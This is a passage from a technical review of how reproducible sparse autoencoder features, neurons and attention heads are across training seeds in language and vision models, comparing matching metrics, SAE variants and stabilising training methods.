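| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues sort each pair by the lower of its two firing rates, which probably exaggerates the trend. Either latent in an unrelated pair can be the rare one, so bad matches tend to fall in the low-frequency rows. Similarities also varied widely within a row, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the two rarest rows. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the least active had none, but many unmatched latents fired more often than the typical latent that recurred in all eight.

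The relation with frequency matters for safety research because the features of interest may be rare. If a model seldom represents an intention to deceive, a latent for that intention would be among the least likely to recur across seeds.

Stability also varies with depth, but the pattern differs between models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the unstable share in GPT-2 fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, for SAEs with 16,384 latents. In Gemma-2-2B it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap in Pythia-160M was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower at both ends.

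Paulo and Belrose also found that wider SAEs overlap less, and concluded that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Results from the larger set of models only partly support this. When the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share fell in seven of nine combinations of model and layer. It fell most at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, from 51% to 32%, while the unstable share there rose from 6% to 47%. But at layer 4 the stable share rose in both GPT-2 (from 34% to 39%) and Pythia-160M (from 42% to 63%), and the unstable share fell in both. The matching rule may explain some of the disagreement. A nearest-neighbour search has more candidates in a wider dictionary and can match several latents to the same one, whereas Paulo and Belrose require a separate partner for each latent.

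### More training data

An SAE can learn to reconstruct activations long before its latents stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and used Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

| Model | SAE | Matched at 5 million tokens | Matched at 25 million | Matched at 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
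| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. For these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction hardly changed as the matches increased. Ghosh and colleagues measured reconstruction by "loss recovered", which is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged and 0 if it raises the loss as much as setting them to zero. The average gap from the reference was 0.007 at 5 million tokens and 0.002 at 50 million.

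This experiment probably shows the effect of data more than the effect of seeds. Ghosh and colleagues print three pairs of matched latents as examples, and in two of them both latents have the same index (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). That would almost never happen with different seeds in dictionaries of this size, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. Independently initialized SAEs would presumably match less well.

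A shared start could also explain another of their results. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents on Gemma-2-2B, though only 2% of latents met the strict rule. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as showing that recognisable counterparts appear before their directions align, but latents that had moved only partway from the same starting vectors would produce the same pattern. One of their example pairs, from a ReLU SAE, falls in the moderate similarity range (0.4 to 0.6), yet one latent fires on medical topics and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

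*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests how the amount of training data affects recurrence between seeds, using runs of 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable latents was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but ever more slowly. More data therefore makes many latents that recur only some of the time recur more often, but this training method seems unlikely to eliminate the unstable group with any practical amount of data.

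### Whether TopK or ReLU SAEs are more stable

Published results seem to conflict on which kind of SAE has features that recur more across seeds. Song and colleagues compared seven kinds on Pythia-160M and found that TopK SAEs scored highest, with a PW-MCC of 0.82, and standard ReLU SAEs scored lowest, with 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK scored 0.79 and ReLU 0.57. But Paulo and Belrose found that on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They also cite earlier studies that used smaller dictionaries and found more than 90% overlap between ReLU SAEs on GPT-2.

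Part of the confusion comes from a 2025 preprint of Song and colleagues' paper, which attributes the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B to standard SAEs, although the SAEs tested were TopK.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides the most useful comparison. It trained several kinds of SAE on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents. Of the SAEs in the table, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs use one dictionary trained to reconstruct activations at several values of $k$ at once.

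| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
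| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about 60 active latents, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, and an SAE that ignores the harder parts of the activations might recur more easily. The difference is smaller between SAEs with similar explained variance. When both explained about 86%, 76% of the ReLU latents and 62% of the TopK latents were stable, though the ReLU SAE needed 91 active latents and the TopK SAE needed 32. JumpReLU was also more stable than TopK when both explained 90.2% of the variance, but by a smaller margin.

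Dead latents are a likely cause of Song and colleagues' opposite ranking. Width can't be the cause, because their Pythia SAEs also had 16,384 latents. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and a latent that never fires has learned little, so its best match in another run will be close to chance. If half of an SAE's latents were dead and matched at 0.1, while the live half matched at 0.85, the PW-MCC would be about 0.47, which is what the ReLU SAEs scored. Song and colleagues don't say how many latents were dead, but their histogram of similarities for ReLU SAEs has a peak near zero, which they attribute to dead latents. Their TopK SAEs had few dead latents.

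The GPT-2 experiment added a loss term that gives dead latents a training signal. A dead latent that stayed near its random starting direction would almost never have a match at the 0.7 threshold, so it would count as unstable. Only 0.3% of latents in the sparser ReLU SAE were unstable, so very few of them can have been dead latents still near their starting directions.

Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each kind of SAE to maximise PW-MCC, which can favour some kinds over others. For TopK on Pythia-160M, they selected $k=20$, the smallest value they tried, and TopK SAEs become more stable as $k$ falls (see the table above). For ReLU SAEs, they selected the largest L1 penalty they tried, and a large penalty can kill latents. The selected SAEs therefore differ in sparsity, and probably in explained variance too.

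The matching rule is a less convincing explanation. The GPT-2 table uses nearest-neighbour matching, which might overstate the overlap for an SAE that has several copies of one feature, but Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one matches and still found more overlap between ReLU SAEs. Ghosh and colleagues' results agree with this, although some of their ReLU SAEs had around 1,000 active latents per token, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK.

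The most plausible interpretation is that features recur across seeds more often in ReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs when nearly all the ReLU latents are alive, but TopK SAEs can look better when a ReLU training recipe leaves much of the dictionary unused. Recalculating PW-MCC over only the live latents, at matched explained variance, would test this.

The high scores Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs also conflict less with the 42% overlap than they seem to. About 83% of their matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, a much looser standard than the strict rule. Their SAEs were also half as wide as those of Paulo and Belrose, who found that narrower and sparser SAEs overlap more.

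### Random networks and partly random SAEs

Automatic explanations are poor evidence that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that latents from SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get plausible explanations. The latents in the random GPT-2 control in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* did too, but most of them did not recur across seeds. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 therefore depend on something it learned, and not just on the architecture or the SAE's training method. This doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those directions as separate units.

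*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead kept the trained network and made part of the SAE random. Its main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. One baseline froze the decoder at its random starting vectors, and another froze the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder vectors move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its starting vector at 0.8 or above. The motivation was that the loss of ordinary SAEs levels off while their decoder vectors are still near where they started.

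The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on most measures. Soft-frozen JumpReLU SAEs with 160 active latents explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones. Soft-frozen BatchTopK SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on explanation scores and did as well or better at causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

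Soft-frozen latents can still learn a great deal, so these close scores don't show that random directions are nearly as good as learned ones. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a learned direction orthogonal to that starting point. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the best match among 73,728 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.1. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter baseline, and it did worse. It explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained BatchTopK SAEs.

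Sparse probing hardly distinguished even SAEs with fully frozen decoders from fully trained ones. This test finds the single latent that best predicts a property of the text, such as its language or topic, and measures that latent's accuracy. With 225 active latents, both kinds of BatchTopK SAE had an accuracy of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, one will often correlate with the property by chance.

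Comparing decoders across seeds would expose a soft-frozen decoder as well as a fully frozen one. Suppose two soft-frozen latents from different seeds start at right angles to each other and to the same feature, then both move as far towards that feature as they can. Their cosine would be $0.6^2 = 0.36$, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Measuring recurrence can therefore detect a failure that explanation scores and sparse probing miss.

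### Whether a useful decomposition has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. On this pragmatic view, SAEs trained with different seeds can divide the space differently and still be useful. Paulo and Belrose contrast this view with the hope that SAEs could find every feature of a model, which might let researchers verify that the model will never lie.

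Their results seriously undermine that hope. Suppose someone searches an SAE for latents related to deception and finds none. If such a latent appears in 10% of runs, they would need 22 independent runs for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the search would cover only features that this kind of SAE can find. Claims about how many features a model has for some topic are vulnerable for the same reason.

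A claim about a particular latent's effect depends much less on recurrence across seeds. If adding the latent's decoder vector to the residual stream makes the model write in French, that effect holds for this model whether or not another SAE contains the same latent. Researchers can test it directly on the frozen network. They need evidence of recurrence only if they also claim that the latent is one of the model's own units, or that others who train an SAE should expect to find it.

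Song and colleagues reply that stability makes a useful decomposition more useful. Explaining thousands of latents is expensive, and researchers can reuse the explanations only if the latents recur. Circuits built from SAE latents are also hard to confirm if the latents change with each run. People who receive a dictionary trained on private data can't check its latents against that data, so agreement between runs is some of the best evidence they could get. In Song and colleagues' tests, matched latents that were more similar also had more similar meanings. GPT-4.1 rated the likeness of their explanations 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

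This reply is a persuasive argument for the practical value of stability, but it doesn't show that a canonical set of features exists. Someone who takes the pragmatic view and defends an SAE as useful also has to show that it is. High scores on the usual metrics are weak evidence of that, given the results of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. A comparison with a frozen-decoder SAE on the actual task would be much stronger evidence.

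Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the features are canonical. The L1 penalty could lead every run to the same dictionary for reasons unrelated to how the model works, as weight decay did for the two-weight autoencoder. The features found can also depend on the width of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose cite work by Leask and colleagues in which a feature of a small SAE is replaced by several more specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, every small SAE might have one latent for French text, while every large one has separate latents for French law and French news. Both results would be perfectly reproducible, but they would conflict on whether French text is one feature or several.

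## Training methods that make features more stable

When several dictionaries fit the activations about equally well, the seed determines which one an SAE learns. Most methods for making SAEs more stable add a constraint that rules out some of these dictionaries. Others search more thoroughly for the best one, or combine several runs.

### Putting the latents in order

Statisticians can stop label switching by numbering mixture components in order of their means. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) similarly imposes an order on SAE latents. At each training step, the method picks a random number $\ell$ and reconstructs the activations from only the first $\ell$ latents. The early latents take part in nearly every step, so the loss is lowest when they represent the most useful features. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, order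 a few nested groups of latents instead, which leaves the order within each group arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that minimizing the loss recovers the true features exactly, from most to least frequent, if the spark condition holds and all codes are nonnegative. This can't be right as stated. Suppose each activation is one of two equally common features, 40 degrees apart, and training keeps either the first latent or both, with equal probability. The true dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly with both latents but misses half of them with only the first, so its average squared error is 0.25. If the first latent instead lies halfway between the two features and is used for both, the error is lower, at $\sin^2 20^\circ \approx 0.12$.

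The method still did well on synthetic data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, where its latents matched the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, its latents appeared in a more consistent order than those of Matryoshka SAEs but agreed less overall, with only roughly the first thousand agreeing more. Reconstruction was also slightly worse.

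Hungarian matching can already pair features across runs when their order is arbitrary, so a fixed order mainly lets researchers skip the matching step. A fixed order makes features recur across runs only if it also changes which features the SAE learns.

### Dictionaries built from the data

An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including in directions the activations never take. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build the dictionary from typical activations instead:

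$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the centres of clusters of activations. Each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres and lies inside the convex hull of the data. $\Lambda$ allows a small deviation. On DINOv2, the average matched cosine between runs was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for TopK SAEs, with almost the same explained variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

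But every run used the same $C$ and started with each dictionary vector equal to one cluster centre, so the decoders were identical before training. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) separated the effect of this shared start from the effect of the constraint. In the paper's results below, distance is one minus the average matched cosine, so lower means more agreement.

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia-160M distance | Pythia-160M explained variance |
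|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

With the shared start, ordinary TopK SAEs agreed more than archetypal ones and reconstructed better. Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest vector in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK. These tests used one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with default settings, so the constraint might help elsewhere. However, Choi and colleagues and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* both left archetypal SAEs out of their comparisons after failing to get them to work well.

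Cosines can also overstate the agreement. If activations have a large mean, all the cluster centres point partly along it. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between different centres was 0.36, and it fell to 0.002 once Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

### Penalties on weights and geometry

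*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared encoder and decoder weights. Like weight decay in the two-weight autoencoder, this favours one solution among many that reconstruct equally well. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, so in practice the penalty shrinks only the encoder weights. The method also uses tied initialisation, which starts each decoder vector as a copy of its encoder vector, so each latent initially writes the same direction it detects.

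For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with $k=40$, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. The paper suggests that most of the benefit may come from having a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents might do as well.

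The penalty also seemed to make latents better at steering the model's text: the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid explanation and could be tested. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the penalised SAE's rate to 8%.

Brzozowski and Chung propose a different constraint in *Aligned Training* (2026), which fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. The encoder therefore responds to the latent's own decoder vector with a strength of 1. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this increased agreement between seeds, and the advantage over TopK kept growing during training. A shared starting point is unlikely to explain that pattern.

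Nelson and colleagues change three things. They let latents be negative, so that one latent can replace two that point in opposite directions. They add a multistep encoder, which revises its code five times. They also penalise similar decoder vectors among latents that compete for the same input. If $S$ is the set of $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to an input, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ \sum_{j\in S,\, j\neq i}\cos^2(d_i,d_j).$$

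This pushes the dictionary towards the restricted isometry property, under which clearly different codes give clearly different activations. With all three changes, runs on synthetic data with randomly oriented features matched almost perfectly in both the dictionary and the active latents, but this was harder to achieve on Pythia-160M.

| SAE on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement (cosine) | Agreement on active latents (Jaccard) |
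|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative latents | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With geometry penalty added | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multistep encoder added | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Negative latents alone gave the most stable SAE. The full method gave the best reconstruction but the least agreement, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to optimisation difficulties. It may also be that real activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, so a more flexible encoder could find more ways to fit them.

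A simpler change is to weight errors in the loss more heavily in directions where activations vary little, since unstable latents may lie there. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tested this on GPT-2. The change reduced the share of unstable latents but substantially lowered the explained variance.

### Searching for each input's code

Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the nonnegative code that minimises

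$$\tfrac12\|x-Dz\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The method then refits the nonzero latents without the L1 penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty causes, and uses the refitted values to update the dictionary. Another penalty separates latents that fire together and have similar decoder vectors. Better codes should make runs less likely to stop at different poor dictionaries.

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on two vision models and two small language models. ConSDL's matched dictionary vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and its matched latents' activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% above the average of the six baselines, but some of those baselines are weak. ConSDL beat the strongest baseline on each measure by 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia-160M, these differences were just −0.8% and 1.1%. ConSDL's reconstruction was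 about as good as the baselines'.

The main drawback is the extra computation. For the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training took about 10 times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing codes afterwards took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues did not test models with billions of parameters.

Their ablations also show that the agreement score can make a dictionary that repeats its easiest features look more stable than one that covers more features. Without the penalty on similar latents, dictionary agreement on Pythia-160M was higher (0.84 instead of 0.81), but about 3,200 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates lowered the score to 0.79.

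### Pooling several runs

Another approach is to train ordinary SAEs from many seeds and keep the latents that recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools the decoder vectors from all the runs, skipping any whose cosine similarity with a vector already in the pool is at least 0.7. It then estimates how often each pooled vector appears across the runs, initializes a new SAE with the 16,384 most frequent ones, and trains it on about 2 million more tokens.

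The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Its score for automatic explanations rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but its scores on two tests of targeted edits fell slightly (from 0.269 to 0.258 and from 0.107 to 0.090). The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, though a modest number was enough. Because it selects latents that recur across runs, a stricter test would be to build two pooled SAEs from separate sets of runs and compare them.

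It may be possible to find the stable latents with less compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. The prediction ranks a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

However, selecting for recurrence can discard important latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied five models whose activations vary mostly along one direction. The 50 most important latents had an average sharing rate of 5% to 11% between seeds, compared with 47% to 63% for the whole dictionary. SAEs split the dominant direction among several latents, and each seed splits it differently. The pooled SAE's extra training also made some of its latents less likely to recur, which suggests that less stable directions help reconstruction.

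### Dictionaries trained jointly on several models

To compare features between models, researchers can also train one dictionary on all of them at once. A crosscoder, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses to follow one model through training, has an encoder and a decoder for each source but a single set of latents. For two models $A$ and $B$ reading the same text,

$$\hat{x}_A = D_A z, \qquad \hat{x}_B = D_B z.$$

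A latent with sizeable decoder vectors in both models counts as shared. Researchers don't have to match latents afterwards, because each latent has the same index in both models by construction.

The training objective can create shared features. Suppose model $A$ has a feature for French text and model $B$ has one for accented letters, and the two usually fire on the same passages. Representing them separately takes two active latents, but a single latent with a decoder vector in each model can represent both. If the number of active latents is limited, training will tend to merge them, and the result will look like a feature that both models have. Some designs require sharing. For example, the crosscoder in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) forces 6% of its decoder vectors to be shared.

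*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one dictionary on three vision models, then uses it to reconstruct one model's activations on an image from another's. It treats any positive explained variance as a sign of shared features. But positive explained variance requires only that one model's activations help predict the other's, which could easily be true of two models that represent the same image with different features.

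Testing on a model left out of training is more informative. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) maps several language models into a common space and trains one SAE in that space on four of them. The SAE explained 89% of the variance for a fifth model, OLMo, and about 86% for the other four. Across the models, it kept 94% to 99% of the benefit of a separately trained SAE, measured by the effect on the model's predictions. This is good evidence that a shared dictionary is useful, but weaker evidence that OLMo has the same features, because the adapter that maps OLMo into the common space may produce some of the agreement. Training a separate SAE on each model and looking for the shared latents in each SAE would test this more directly.

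### Whether stable features are true features

Principal component analysis (PCA) can return the same directions on every run without recovering the true features. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. Suppose two independent features have equal variance and directions $a$ and $b$, 60 degrees apart. With enough data, every run of PCA returns $a+b$ and $a-b$, which have absolute cosines of 0.87 and 0.5 with each feature. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that rotating the dictionary doesn't change PCA's reconstruction loss, so minimising that loss can't select the rotation that makes the codes sparse. Ordering the directions by variance makes the answer unique, but it doesn't make the directions match the features.

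Fel and colleagues also found that a more stable method can be less accurate. They made collages of four objects and tested how well single latents could detect each object from DINOv2's activations. Convex NMF, an older matrix factorisation method, had the highest stability in their main comparison (0.93) but an accuracy of only 76%. TopK SAEs had a stability of 0.54 and an accuracy of 81%, and PCA had an accuracy of 80%. Archetypal SAEs were about as stable as convex NMF, but their accuracy was about 95%.

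A short calculation shows when agreement is evidence of truth. Suppose latents from two runs both have cosine $r$ with a true feature, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the directions of their errors. The cosine between the latents is

$$r^2 + (1-r^2)\cos(e,e').$$

If the errors are unrelated, $\cos(e,e')$ is near zero in high dimensions and the agreement is about $r^2$. Two latents that agree at 0.81 would then each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true feature. If the errors are identical across runs, as in PCA, the latents agree perfectly whatever $r$ is.

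Wang and colleagues' synthetic results include both situations. Their ordered SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true features, so unrelated errors would give an agreement of about 0.66, which is what they measured. Ordinary SAEs had an average cosine of 0.48, which would give an agreement of 0.23, but the measured agreement was 0.57. Chance matches probably account for some of the excess, and shared errors for the rest.

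The best evidence that agreement between training runs indicates correct features comes from Choi and colleagues' synthetic tests, where agreement correlated with recovery of the true features (0.90 for dictionaries). Each data point was one method in one setting, so much of the correlation may reflect that both scores fall in harder settings. The activations were also sparse sums of randomly oriented features, the structure every method was designed to find, so a shared bias like PCA's had little chance to appear.

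The correlation is a reasonable guide when runs start from different weights, few latents are duplicates, and the activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. It is less reliable when the dictionary is the wrong size, as with Song and colleagues' wide SAEs.

Longer training can also make every run recover the true features less well. In Tajfar and Tajfar's synthetic experiment, the share of features that met their strict standard for recovery fell in all three seeds, from about two thirds after 5,000 steps to between 22% and 33% after 10,000.

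Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. If the runs start far apart and converge, a shared starting point can't explain their agreement. The runs could still share a bias, because a linear autoencoder trained to find the PCA directions would also converge from different starts. Comparing methods is a better check for shared bias. If ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and ConSDL all find the same direction, a common error is less likely, although all three assume that features are directions.

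Even with a more stable method, how finely features are divided can depend on the size of the dictionary. On CLIP, a vision model, ConSDL learned one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary. In a dictionary four times as large, six latents matched it, representing features such as fur, tails and puppies. Across the four models, 45% to 55% of the consistent latents in the small dictionary had at least two counterparts in the large one, compared with 12% to 37% for ReLU SAEs.

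## Neurons and attention heads in separately trained language models

The SAE experiments mostly kept the network frozen, so they can't show whether a separately trained network would have the same neurons and attention heads. To test this, researchers train the network more than once and match neurons and heads across runs by what they do on the same text.

### Neurons that recur

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this for neurons in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, with five seeds of each. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation $\rho_{ij}^{m}$ between the activations of each neuron $i$ in one model and each neuron $j$ in another model $m$. A neuron's best correlation can be fairly high even if no single neuron in the other model does the same job, because many neurons may each carry a little of the same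 signal. As a baseline, they therefore replaced the other model's neurons with random mixtures of the neurons in each layer and found the best correlation again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference, averaged over the four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{m}\Big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). They suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same depth and width as GPT-2 small.

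The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and it is hard to reach. Suppose a neuron responds equally to French text and to dates, while its best match in another model responds equally to French text and to recipes. If the three signals are independent and equally strong, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5, and subtracting the baseline takes them below the threshold. A French neuron would also fall below the threshold if the other model spread its French signal over fifty neurons. So 1% to 5% is an estimate of how many individual neurons recur, and the models could share much more information than that.

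Universal neurons are also unusual in being off most of the time and occasionally firing very strongly, as expected of a neuron that detects a single thing. Most of them have clear interpretations. Some, mostly in the first two layers, fire on one particular word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a universal neuron that fires on the letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic such as Japan. Many of these neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, which makes a good match in another model easier to find.

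Gurnee and colleagues also found that some neurons raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, while others lower it. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that promote tokens become more common after about the middle layer, and neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them near the end. This pattern holds even though nearly 99% of neurons have no close counterpart in the other models. A claim about how many neurons of some type a layer contains can therefore carry over to a new run even when a claim about a particular neuron does not.

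A few neurons have less obvious functions. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large output weights but barely changes any token's score relative to the others. When it fires, it lengthens the residual vector, and the normalisation that follows shrinks the vector's other components, which makes the model's prediction less confident. Other neurons make an attention head attend to the first token of the text, which effectively switches the head off. The interventions behind these findings show what the neurons do, but they used at most one seed of each model size, so they don't show how reliably such neurons recur.

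### Attention heads that recur

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on attention heads in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 1,210 GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Of these configurations, 24 were small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimisers. They trained each of these from 50 seeds. The other two configurations were GPT-2 small with each optimiser, which they trained from 5 seeds each.

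A head's attention pattern is a table of how much each token attends to each earlier token. The rows and columns refer to tokens, so researchers can compare the tables from two networks directly, without first aligning the residual streams. Let $A_h^{m}(p)$ be the table for head $h$ of run $m$ on prompt $p$. Bali and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of two heads' tables over a set $P$ of 100 prompts, found the best match in the same layer of each other run $n$, and averaged over the $N-1$ other runs:

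$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h^{m}(p),\,A_j^{n}(p)\big).$$

In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end. The other deep models had a similar dip around the middle, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match heads in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so few of the low scores come from heads whose match is in a different layer.

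Adding weight decay by training with AdamW instead of Adam made heads more stable in the 8-layer and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs. It made little difference to shallow models with MLPs, and the models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser. Weight decay must have an effect here beyond the one it had in the two-weight autoencoder, because weight changes that preserve each head's function also preserve its attention pattern.

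Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, though the correlation ranged from −0.96 to −0.03. They also report correlations for two-layer models, but a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1. The evidence that large query weights do harm is weaker than the evidence from the comparison of the two optimisers that weight decay helps, because the split of size between a head's query and key weights is arbitrary.

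### What the stability score measures

A head can score high because it recurs across runs or because its layer is full of similar heads. If every head in a layer had nearly the same attention pattern in every run, any of them would match any other, and the layer would score close to 1. The score also allows several heads to share one match. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer and found the most similarity in early and late layers and the least in the middle layers. Stability scores follow the same pattern, so at least some of the apparent stability of early and late layers may come from each head having more potential close matches.

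The low scores in the middle layers are more informative. A distinctive head could still score 1 if every run had a copy of it, so an average of 0.70 means many runs lack a close copy. Subtracting a baseline, as Gurnee and colleagues did for neurons, would make the layers easier to compare. The baseline could be the similarity between a head and the others in its layer.

Attention heads often attend to the first token when they are inactive. Suppose that, from each position, two heads put all their attention on a single token. Both choose the first token from 90% of positions, and they choose different tokens from the other 10%. Their attention patterns then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though the heads perform different functions whenever they are active.

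Short prompts raise the score further. The first token can attend only to itself, and the second token's previous token is the first token. A head that always attends to the previous token therefore agrees with a head that always attends to the first token at two positions, which gives a cosine of 0.4 on a 5-token prompt and 0.04 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer and attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall is probably because these two positions make up a smaller share of a longer prompt.

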